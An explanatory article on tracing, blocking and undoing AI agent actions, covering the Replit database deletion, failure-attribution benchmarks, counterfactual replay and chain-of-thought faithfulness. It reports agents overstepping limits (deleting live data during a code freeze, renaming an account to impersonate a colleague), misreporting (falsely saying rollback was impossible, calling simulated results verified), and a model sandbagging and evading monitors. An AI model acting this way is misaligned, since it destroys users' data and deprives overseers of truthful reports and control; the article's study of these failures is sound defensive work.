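# Tools for explaining, blocking and undoing the actions of AI agents

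## How an agent acts, and where a developer can step in

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. Developers use agents to write and test software, and companies have begun to use them for parts of ordinary business processes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that automates loan approval. Because an agent acts on real files, databases and accounts, the people who run it need to be able to find out why it took an action, stop an action that is wrong in its circumstances, and undo one that has already taken effect.

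### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days making an app with Replit. Replit users describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes the code, runs it and publishes it. On 18 July Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted his live production database. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025): "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

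A code freeze was in force at the time, so nobody, including the agent, was supposed to change anything. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction from the agent's own replies as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr's later account counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) gives the same number from a video in which Lemkin was also complaining about a database of invented people, so some of the eleven may not have been about the freeze.

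In its first message about the loss, the agent said that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared the data since Lemkin last logged in. It didn't mention its own part. When Lemkin asked outright whether it had deleted everything without permission, it said yes and listed causes, including "I panicked instead of thinking". He then asked about a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version. The agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. These messages appear in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*.

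The reply about the rollback was wrong. In a post that The Register dates to 19 July, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work." Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, credited the platform's checkpoints (saved states that a project can return to) in a statement to IT Brew, the trade publication that ran *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. The two descriptions could both be accurate if Lemkin started the rollback by hand, but neither outlet gives the steps.

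Purvis also conceded that the agent's statement was false, saying that it "hallucinated and told him it's not possible to restore." TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports a more specific cause from Masad, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The restore feature was two months old. Soto (2025) had described it in *Replit App History*, published on 21 May on the site of Neon, the company that supplies Replit's databases. Each checkpoint covered both the code and the database, and Neon typically kept up to seven days of data history.

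So the only explanation Lemkin had was the agent's own account, which was false on the point that mattered most to him. A model's statement about its own conduct is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it reports what produced the action. The agent said there was no undo, but there was one, and SaaStr said the agent's message "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known what he later learned, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

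Nothing checked whether the action suited its circumstances. In messages reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, the agent identifies the command as `npm run db:push`. Scripts with that name usually change a database to match the schema, the description of tables and columns in the app's code. Prisma, which makes such a tool, warns that these commands are for development and delete any data that no longer matches the schema. That is usually harmless on a test database, but Lemkin's development and production versions shared a single database, which he had not realised, so the command could empty the live tables.

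The freeze existed only as text that the model received. Nothing in the platform enforced it, and according to SaaStr a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that no such freeze could be enforced.

Masad's post confirms that the agent deleted production data, but the evidence for how it happened is weaker. The name of the command, the order of events and the "panic" all come from the agent's own messages, and what it said about the rollback proved false. To find out what had happened, a developer would have needed a record that the agent did not write.

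### One turn of the agent loop

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles its input, carries out its tool calls and keeps its state. Huo and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a reactive system that perceives an environment, updates its internal state, and generates actions that change the environment, which it then perceives again. This cycle can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. Unlike conventional software, an agent may act differently when run twice from the same input.

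The example below is a simplified version of the turn in which the Replit agent emptied the database, with invented details where the public accounts have gaps.

1. The harness assembles the model input, the exact text and tool definitions that the model receives at this step. Here that would be the instruction to make no changes, the conversation so far, a database query that has just come back empty, and the description of a tool for running shell commands. A developer can record this text in full. It is worth doing at once, since the harness will build a different input for the next step.

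2. The model produces a proposed tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments: run a shell command, with the argument `npm run db:push`. Nothing outside the harness has changed yet. The developer can record the call, together with any reasoning that the model wrote before it.

3. The harness checks the call. This is where a developer can block. The harness can let the call through, refuse it, or hold it until a person has approved it. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, built the last of these into a scheduling agent, which shows the proposed meeting and asks for confirmation before booking it.

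4. The harness executes the call, and the environment changes. Any copy from which the developer hopes to restore the old data has to exist by now. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical jobs such as database updates to a fixed script, partly because a script can write an "undo file" before it acts, with the original state or the exact reverse operation in it.

5. The tool returns a result, perhaps a line of text reporting success. The developer can record the result and, separately, what changed. The two can differ a good deal: a line that reads "changes applied" gives no hint that a thousand rows have gone.

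6. The harness updates its state. It adds the call and the result to the conversation, and it may revise a plan or a memory file. A developer can save a checkpoint here, stop the loop, or return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. Otherwise the next turn begins.

Over a whole run, these steps make up a trajectory, the ordered sequence of model inputs, actions and results. A trace is the stored record of a trajectory. Huo and colleagues also use "trajectory" for the record, and list four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the observation that came back. Separate terms are useful because a trace can leave out part of what happened. For example, a trace with only those four items might not include the full model input.

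Trajectories often exceed 40 steps when an agent is resolving a reported problem in a software project, and the text of a long task can exceed one hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). A conventional program often stops with an error where it fails, but an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and carry on, and the damage may show only at the end. Developers therefore often notice or block a failure at a later step than the one that caused it. If the Replit agent's account is right, the trouble began with a query that returned nothing, before the agent had proposed any destructive command.

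The check in step 3 can use parts of an action's context that are missing from the model's input. That context consists of the task, the earlier steps, the origin of the data used, the state of the environment and the permissions in force. In Lemkin's case, the agent's instructions included the freeze, but it is not known whether the input also made clear that the development database was the live one. Lemkin himself had not understood this. A harness can look up which database a command will reach and whether that database holds customers' records, and it can refuse the command on those grounds regardless of what the model has taken into account.

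The repairs Masad announced intervene at several points in the loop. Replit began to separate development from production databases automatically, which changes what step 4 can affect, since a command issued during development would reach only test data. It made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering questions about recovery, which changes the model input. It promised a planning mode in which the user could talk to the agent without putting the code at risk, and which would therefore stop changes to the project before execution. Masad also pointed to a one-click restore for the whole project.

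Of these measures, separating the databases looks the strongest, because it does not depend on the model following an instruction or giving a correct answer. The documentation search makes a false answer about rollback less likely, but the user still relies on the agent for that answer. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since a user who leaves that mode to get work done again has an agent that can change things.

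### Agent state and environment state

Steps 4 and 6 both change something that a developer might later want to put back, but they change different things. Agent state is what the harness keeps for the agent: conversation, plan and memory. Environment state is what the agent acts on: files, databases, accounts and outside services. After an agent has deleted one customer from a database, the two might look like this:

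```
Agent state:        the conversation ends "Deleted customer 17. 1 row affected."
Environment state:  the customers table has no row 17.
```

If the developer restores only the agent state, the conversation goes back to a point before the deletion but the row is still missing, so the agent will carry on as though customer 17 existed. Restoring only the database brings the row back but leaves the record of its deletion in the conversation.

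The distinction matters when a developer reruns a failed agent. If the agent has dropped a table, a guide from Neon warns, "you cannot simply retry the prompt", because the developer has to repair the data first. The guide recommends saving the conversation history and tool calls together with a snapshot of the database, so that the developer can restore both to the same moment. Replit's rollback, as Soto described it in May 2025, similarly loaded the code and the agent's memory from the chosen checkpoint and matched them with the database as it stood at that checkpoint.

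Replit has since changed what a rollback restores. According to its documentation, a checkpoint still captures project files, conversation, agent memory and database contents, but a rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user selects that option. The option covers only the development database, and recovering production data requires a separate point-in-time restore. Caution makes sense here, because returning a live database to yesterday's state also discards whatever customers did today. But if a user accepts the default after a mistaken deletion, the agent's conversation returns to a point before the deletion while the data is still missing from the database.

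A snapshot can't capture all of an agent's environment. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rewind feature for agents' changes to files and databases, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. Restoring a checkpoint can remove the record of a transfer from the agent's conversation, but it doesn't return the money.

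## Recording a run and finding the step that made it fail

Developers need to know where a run went wrong before they can choose a checkpoint to return to or change the agent to prevent the same failure. Finding that point depends on what the harness recorded during the run.

### What a trace has to hold

The simplest trace is a log of messages. Five Microsoft developers interviewed for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) had their agents write every message to the console, saved the output as one text file and read it afterwards.

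A log like this can omit a good deal of what a diagnosis requires. In the invented example below, a support agent has to close the account of a customer named Jana Meyer, whose e-mail address is in the request. The agent deletes a different customer called Meyer. The message log might keep this much of the deletion:

```
step 9   call     delete_customer(id=17)
step 9   result   "Deleted. 1 row affected."
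```

A fuller trace of the same step might look like this:

```
step               9
model              support-model, version 2026-08-14, temperature 0.7
model input        inputs/0009.txt (complete text)
tool definitions   tools/v8.json
argument source    id=17, from the agent's note at step 4
proposed call      delete_customer(id=17)
check verdict      allowed by rule 3, "support agent may close accounts"
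executed call      delete_customer(id=17), call id c-0931
result             "Deleted. 1 row affected."
effect             database transaction 88213: 1 row removed from customers,
                   42 rows removed from orders
```

From the message log a developer learns that the agent deleted customer 17. The number's origin, in a note five steps earlier, is missing, and so are the 42 lost orders. Each part of the fuller record answers a question that is hard to answer later:

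| Record | Question in the Meyer case |
|---|---|
| Exact model input | Was Jana Meyer's e-mail address still in the text when the model chose a customer, or had the harness cut it to save space? |
| Tool definitions | Did the description of the deletion tool mention that it also removes orders? |
| Arguments, as proposed and as executed | Did the harness or a person change the call before it ran? |
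| Result | What did the agent learn about the deletion? |
| Model version and sampling settings | Can a developer rerun the step under the same conditions? |
| Check verdict | Did a check allow the deletion, or did no check run? |
| Identifiers linking the call to its effect | Which database transaction does someone have to reverse? |

The identifiers are easy to neglect because the agent can finish its task without them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that agent frameworks often keep no record of which outside effects they have already released.

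The model version and settings matter because a failure may not recur when a developer runs the task again. Huo and colleagues point out that the developer may then be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a change in the environment. One setting, temperature, controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Recording the version and settings doesn't remove that randomness, but it lets the developer repeat the run with the same ones, as long as the provider still offers that version of the model.

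The harness has to write these entries itself, because an agent's own account can be false, as it was at Replit. The trace should also include any reasoning the model wrote before a call, although that reasoning may not show what caused the call.

### Where the error enters, where it shows, and where a correction helps

Suppose that the full trace of the Meyer run contains these events:

```
step 2    plan: "find the customer by surname, then close the account"
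step 4    search for "Meyer" returns customers 17 and 71; the agent notes 17
step 6    record 17 shows another e-mail address; the agent ignores it
step 9    the agent deletes customer 17
step 12   a final test finds Jana Meyer's account still open
```

The error enters at step 2, where the plan assumes that a surname identifies one person, and becomes visible at step 12. Correcting a different step might have saved the run. If the agent had noted customer 71 at step 4, it would probably have closed the right account despite its careless plan.

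Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal definition of this last kind of step. Let τ be a trajectory, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the new trajectory τ′. The mistake at step t is a decisive error if

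```
Z(τ) = 1   and   Z(τ′) = 0
```

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Which step is decisive depends partly on what one assumes about the agent's later actions. If the definition is read literally, the plan at step 2 is decisive, because the agent is then assumed to act correctly from that step on. But a real agent with a better plan might still pick the wrong Meyer at step 4.

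There may also be several steps that could reasonably be blamed for a failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *DoVer* that different interventions could each repair the same failed run, and they conclude that blaming a single step is often ill-posed. In the Meyer run, a correction at step 4, 6 or 9 might be enough. Which step matters depends on the developer's purpose. A developer improving the agent's planning will look at step 2, while one who wants to block wrong deletions needs a check at step 9.

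### Reading the trace

The most direct way to find the step is for a person to read the trace, but this is slow. The developers Epperson and colleagues interviewed said a single task involved 50 to 100 messages or more, many of them long. Some were hard to interpret individually, such as the output of a script an agent had written.

Zhang and colleagues measured how long it takes people to diagnose failed runs when they built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several agents with different roles pass messages to each other, here to answer questions that require web searches and work with files. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent responsible, the step of the decisive error and the reason. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a combined average of about 27 minutes per failure.

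The annotators spent much of that time checking information outside the log. If an agent had failed to find a fact on a website, the annotator had to visit the site to see whether the fact was there. The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these in discussion. Often, several agents had made mistakes in the same run, and the annotators had to decide which mistake was the most serious. The labels are careful judgements, but nobody tested them by rerunning the agents.

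Tools can make the log of a run easier to read. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners about the gaps in existing debugging tools, then built one that combines a visual log, expert feedback and error detection by a language model.

### Asking a model to judge

A language model can also do the reading. Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures:

- All at once: the model receives the task and the whole log, and names the agent and the step.
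- Step by step: the model receives the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides whether the mistake lies in the first or second half of the log, then does the same with the chosen half until one step remains.

Binary search needs about six decisions for a 50-step log, but a wrong decision at the start permanently excludes the step that caused the failure. The step-by-step procedure stops at an early mistake even if that mistake was harmless.

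The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. On the longer runs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, no method exceeded 8.77% for the step. A developer who relied on these methods would usually examine the wrong step.

Later scores are higher. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) compares how well several methods find the exact step that made a run fail when the judge isn't given the right answer to the task. The first column covers 126 runs, averaging 8.7 steps, by teams of agents that a program assembled. The second covers 58 Magentic-One runs, averaging 51.6 steps.

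| Method | Program-built teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Always the longest step | 18.2% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 29.5% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B, a model trained to find such errors | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Classifier by Cha and colleagues | 36.5% | 24.1% |

The classifier uses simple features, such as a step's position and length, and makes no calls to a language model. Cha and colleagues trained it on other labelled runs from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. On the Magentic-One runs, its score amounts to 14 correct answers out of 58. Always choosing the longest step gives 11, as many as Claude Sonnet 4 got.

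The judges in this comparison are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But in their 2026 overview, Huo and colleagues still describe the accuracy of the best models as modest. They report two attempts to give the judge less to read. AgentRx has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy, tests every step against them and gives the judge a list of the results. A method for coding agents hides irrelevant output and lets an investigating model retrieve details when it needs them.

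Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful. Wang and colleagues searched all 184 logs with a script and found the same crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. The model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and this ended the run. In 25 of the 26 cases, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these 25 runs. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but the annotators had no way to record that the harness supplied the answer. A trace that named the component that produced each output would have made this obvious.

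### Replaying the run with one step changed

Reading and judging a recorded run both produce a hypothesis about why it failed. The developer can test that hypothesis with counterfactual replay, which means returning the agent to a recorded step, changing one thing and letting the run continue.

AGDebugger, the tool that Epperson and colleagues built after their interviews, lets a person look by hand for the step that made a run fail. It saves a checkpoint before each message, including state that the agents' actions might have changed. The user can go back to an earlier message, edit it and restart the agents from there. An overview shows the original conversation together with the edited versions to help the user keep track of them.

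In a two-part study, fourteen people used the tool first to diagnose failed runs, then to edit messages and steer the agents to a correct result. The tasks were two web research questions that the researchers' own agents had consistently got wrong. One was how many at-bats a Yankee had in the 1977 season, which the agents answered wrongly after exchanging 71 messages. Participants mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified what they asked of an agent, or changed the plan. The study is small, but it shows that people can use replay to test their ideas about a failure.

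Epperson and colleagues say that how to tell whether an edit had any effect is still an open problem. An agent that fails once may succeed the next time with nothing changed, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that the edit helped. The procedure below therefore repeats each rerun and compares it with a control, in which the recorded action is left unchanged.

```
Input:  a failed trace with a checkpoint before each step
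        a test of success
        N, the number of repeats
        g, the smallest gain that matters

For each candidate step t:
    Control. Repeat N times:
        restore agent state and environment state to just before t
        insert the recorded action at t
        let the agent continue to the end and apply the test
    control(t) = share of these runs that succeed

    For each proposed correction c of step t, repeat N times:
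        restore agent state and environment state to just before t
        insert c at t
        let the agent continue to the end and apply the test
    changed(t, c) = share of these runs that succeed

    Take the correction c with the highest share.
    If there were several corrections, run c another N times
    and use only the new share.
    gain(t) = changed(t, c) - control(t)

Return the earliest step whose gain is at least g
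and too large to put down to chance.
If there is none, report that no single step was found.
```

The extra runs help check whether the best correction succeeded by luck, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Reruns need to restore the environment as well as the agent, and use stand-ins for outside services to avoid repeating real payments or messages.

Here is how the procedure might go for the Meyer run with ten repeats. The results are invented. A run succeeds if the agent closes Jana Meyer's account and leaves the others alone.

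| Step | Correction | Control | Changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plan to match the e-mail address as well | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Note customer 71 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 6 | Point out that the e-mail addresses differ | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.7 |
| 9 | Delete customer 71 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

Correcting step 9 gives the largest gain, but this is hardly informative, because making the agent delete the right customer directly fixes the outcome. Corrections close to the harmful action will often give the largest gain for this reason, so the procedure returns the earliest step whose correction gives a clear gain.

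Suppose the developer cares about gains of 0.2 or more. Step 2 passes that threshold, but the evidence for it is weak. If the better plan had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would still appear about 17% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures). For step 4 the figure is below 0.1%, so after ten repeats the procedure returns step 4.

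The developer might then run step 2 fifty times each way and get 10 successes against 25. The success rates are the same as before, but a gap this large would now occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the step identified as the cause changes from step 4 to step 2. A report that "step 4 caused the failure" therefore needs to include the number of repeats.

The ten-repeat table takes 80 reruns, even though it covers only four of the twelve steps and tries one correction for each. The number of reruns grows with the number of steps, corrections and repeats, and soon becomes impractical for an agent that works for hours.

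### Automating the replay

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for the step that made a single agent's run fail. It logs each step's type, such as reasoning, tool call or final answer, and the earlier steps it depends on. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. CausalFlow inserts each one and recomputes the rest of the run. A step scores 1 if any of its corrections makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. When several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the least text.

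CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across four benchmarks. Bonagiri and colleagues compared it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods in which a model criticises its own answer and writes a new one. The last column gives the better result of those two methods, each measured on its own failures.

| Benchmark | How they tested a repair | CausalFlow | Better rewriting method |
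|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Model's prediction | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | 21.3% |
| MBPP, short Python programs | Running the program | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | 80.3% |
| SealQA Hard, web research | Model's prediction | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp, medical web research | Model's prediction | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | 6.7% |

The repair rates in the middle column should be read with caution because only the MBPP repairs clearly rest on running something again. For the other benchmarks, a language model estimated whether the changed run would have ended correctly. The researchers reviewed 30 of these repairs on each of the two web benchmarks, SealQA Hard and MedBrowseComp. Leaving out unclear cases, they agreed with the model on 90.9% and 86.2% of them, respectively. Adjusting for the disagreements would lower the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

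On MBPP, where the test is most reliable, Self-Refine repaired almost twice as large a share as CausalFlow. Its rewrites were bigger, though, so CausalFlow may still be more useful for finding which part was wrong. The paper's MBPP counts are also inconsistent, because 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the stated total of 947 tasks.

Another problem is that the model proposing the corrections could see the right answer. The model was instructed not to use the answer directly, but a correction that puts the answer into a step will make the run succeed whether or not that step was at fault. When the model couldn't see the answer, the share of successful corrections on SealQA Hard fell from 62.6% to 41.4%. It fell by six points on MedBrowseComp, barely changed on GSM8K and rose by six points on MBPP. Developers often don't have the right answer, so the lower figure for web research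 is probably the better guide.

CausalFlow also calculates its score without control runs. If an agent would succeed on one in ten unchanged reruns, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and in those cases a step that didn't cause the failure would score 1. The score is good for finding a correction that might work, but the repeated procedure above gives better evidence about the cause.

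Writing the detailed log also lowered the agent's accuracy. On GSM8K, it solved 75.0% of problems when it had to write typed steps with their dependencies, compared with 88.1% when it answered freely. CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy back to 88.1%. A harness that records steps from the outside might avoid this loss, since the model wouldn't have to change how it writes.

To repair a failed run, an agent needs to know what went wrong as well as where to start again. In *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026), an agent looks for the earliest step that the evidence from its run contradicts, keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. On 120 shopping tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the plain agent solved 50.8%. When the agent judged for itself which requirements it had missed, it solved 55.8%. When it learned from the benchmark's evaluator exactly which requirements were unmet,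 but not how to meet them, it solved 98.3%. On these tasks, the agent could repair nearly everything once it knew what was wrong, but it was poor at finding that out alone.

### Predicting the result of a replay

Cha and colleagues try to make most replays unnecessary. Their predictor, BranchPoint-Latent, estimates which events in a trace would have the greatest effect in a replay, so that a developer can do just a few reruns, focused on those events.

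The predictor learned from replays of a large collection of traces. Each replay removed one event to measure how much the outcome, the later state and the course of the run changed. The predictor learned to rank events by this effect using 13 features of the original trace, including an event's place in the flow of messages, how long the agents kept a piece of information in memory, and signs of uncertainty. Ranking the events in a new trace takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor and requires no replay.

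Cha and colleagues tested the predictor on types of trace it hadn't seen in training. On average, its top five events included 93% of the five events with the largest measured effect, compared with 73% for an earlier, simpler version. Choosing five events at random gets about 45%, so many of the traces must be short enough that five events make up a good part of them.

A developer should treat the ranking as a list of places to look. The predictor learned what happens when an event is removed, which can differ from what happens when it is corrected. If a wrong note is removed, for example, the agent may write it again. An event can also have a large effect without being a mistake. The training replays were deterministic, and most of the traces were adapted from datasets for question answering, summarising and programming. Real agents behave more randomly, and Cha and colleagues warn that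 the results may not carry over fully to systems in use.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues studied how errors moved through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, 88 from Who&When and 7 from MAD, another public collection. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each complete trace and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. The researchers do not report checking its annotations against those of humans, so the figures are one model's readings of the traces.

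The human labels for Who&When allow a partial comparison. In 40 of the 88 runs, the model placed the origin of the error at the step that the human label marks as the decisive error. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on, as in steps 2 and 4 of the Meyer run. It chose a later step in the remaining 11. In most of these, the agents had repaired the labeled mistake, and a different one led to the failure.

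In the Who&When runs, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. That is about step 6 in a run of 33 steps, the median length for Magentic-One in this sample. The failure became visible much later, after a median of another 67% of the run. A developer who reads only the last few steps will therefore usually miss the original error.

Across all 95 runs, the most common error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, with 40 cases. In another 25 cases, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a search result it had never obtained. Some agents passed a placeholder to a tool instead of a real value, and the tool reported success.

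In 68 runs, or 72%, the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some kind of response followed in 34. None of the responses fully removed the faulty state, and four removed part of it. The agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, so they soon got stuck again. In the Meyer run, an agent that did this would search for unpaid invoices in a different way while still treating customer 17 as Jana Meyer.

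These results don't show how often agents recover from errors in general. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed and corrected its mistake. It is also unknown how often a check that reacts to contradicting evidence would interrupt a run that was going well.

The annotating model also judged which remedies could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, the highest share of any remedy. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents with any of these remedies, so the figures are only estimates. They also leave out combinations of remedies. In 34 runs a second, independent fault contributed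 to the failure, so correcting one step might not have saved the run.

The agents in the sample were answering questions or writing programs in closed test environments, and none of them changed a shared or third-party system. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent did. In a simulated software company, the agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of looking him up, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never changed the account's name back.

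## Explaining why the model chose an action

Knowing which step made a run fail doesn't tell a developer why the model acted as it did there. In the Meyer run, a search for the surname returned customers 17 and 71, and the agent noted 17. Replay can show that this choice made the run fail. But unless the developer finds out why the model picked 17, the agent may make the same mistake with the next customer.

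### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explaining an action means explaining why the model chose it over a particular alternative. For example, suppose an agent that had to close an account noted customer 17 rather than customer 71. The need to close an account is a true reason for noting customer 17, but it applies equally to customer 71. A useful explanation identifies something that favoured customer 17.

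Suppose the agent says it chose customer 17 because that customer had been active more recently. This explanation is plausible, meaning it would convince a reader who knows the circumstances. It is faithful only if the activity dates helped produce the choice, so that changing them would change the choice. The true reason might be one that sounds worse, such as that customer 17 came first in the list.

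To test an explanation, a developer can remove the factor it names and see whether the action becomes less likely. Let x be the model input, a the action and f the factor:

```
effect(f) = P(a | x) - P(a | x without f)
```

The developer can estimate both probabilities by sampling the step repeatedly. This takes much less computation than replaying whole runs, because each sample needs only one call to the model and the harness doesn't carry out the action. Here are some invented results for step 4, with 20 samples per row. A list always has some order, so the developer reverses the order instead of removing it.

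| Model input | Chose customer 17 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 18 of 20 (0.90) | |
| Without the activity dates | 17 of 20 (0.85) | 0.05 |
| With the two customers in reverse order | 3 of 20 (0.15) | 0.75 |

The model chose 17 mainly because it came first. The activity dates may also have had a small effect. With 20 samples per row, their true effect could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.25, and only more samples would narrow that range.

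The test can also miss a cause. If an earlier message mentioned customer 17, that message and the order of the list might each be enough to produce the choice. Removing only the message or changing only the order would then have little effect, so the developer should also try doing both at once.

Developers can draw on four sources for an explanation, and these differ in what they can show and what access they require.

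| Source | What it can show | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| An account the agent gives afterwards | A possible reason, still to be tested | Any model |
| Reasoning written before the action | Factors the model put into words before it acted | The full reasoning text, which some providers withhold |
| Behaviour after a change to the model input | Whether a chosen part of the input made the action more likely | The recorded input and many calls to the same model |
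| Measurements inside the model | Concepts the model represents but may not write down | The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training |

### Asking the agent afterwards

An agent's later explanation of an action, such as the Replit agent's account of its "panic", may not give the real cause. If the harness has since dropped the earlier reasoning from the conversation, the model has less information about the action than a developer who has the trace.

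A model can also review its own work in a fresh session. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tried this on solutions in which a model had presented a plainly illogical step as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged an illogical step in all 13 of its solutions where a person had confirmed such an error. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of its other solutions, out of 69 in all, so flagging those 13 is weaker evidence than it seems. Finding an error on review also doesn't show that the model noticed it while writing.

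Explanations that an agent gives after acting are still an easy source of hypotheses. In the Meyer example, the agent's remark about activity dates gave the developer something specific to remove.

### The reasoning written before the action

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This text is more likely to be part of the cause of an action than an explanation written afterward, because the model takes it as input when it generates the action. However, factors the model never mentions may also influence the action.

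Researchers measure such omissions by planting hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledged the hint. Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that reasoning models often did not mention the hint. One of them, DeepSeek R1, acknowledged it in 39% of cases, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same problem.

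*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separately examines the reasoning and the answer the user sees in 10,506 cases where a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The figure for "both" can be calculated from the other three.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
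| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 87.7% of cases, but the answer acknowledged it in only 32.8%. A developer whose trace keeps only the agent's messages to the user would lose most of this evidence.

These figures depend heavily on how acknowledgements are identified. *Lie to Me* used two automatic classifiers. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while a classifier that combined a search for text patterns with a second model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that invite the model to agree with the user, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. This makes it risky to compare the 39% from 2025 with the higher figures from 2026.

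The researchers in the hint studies knew what the reasoning ought to mention, because they had planted the hints. Developers have a harder time checking an agent's reasoning, because its input can contain hundreds of possible influences that nobody planted.

Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its monitorability was lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's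 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths.

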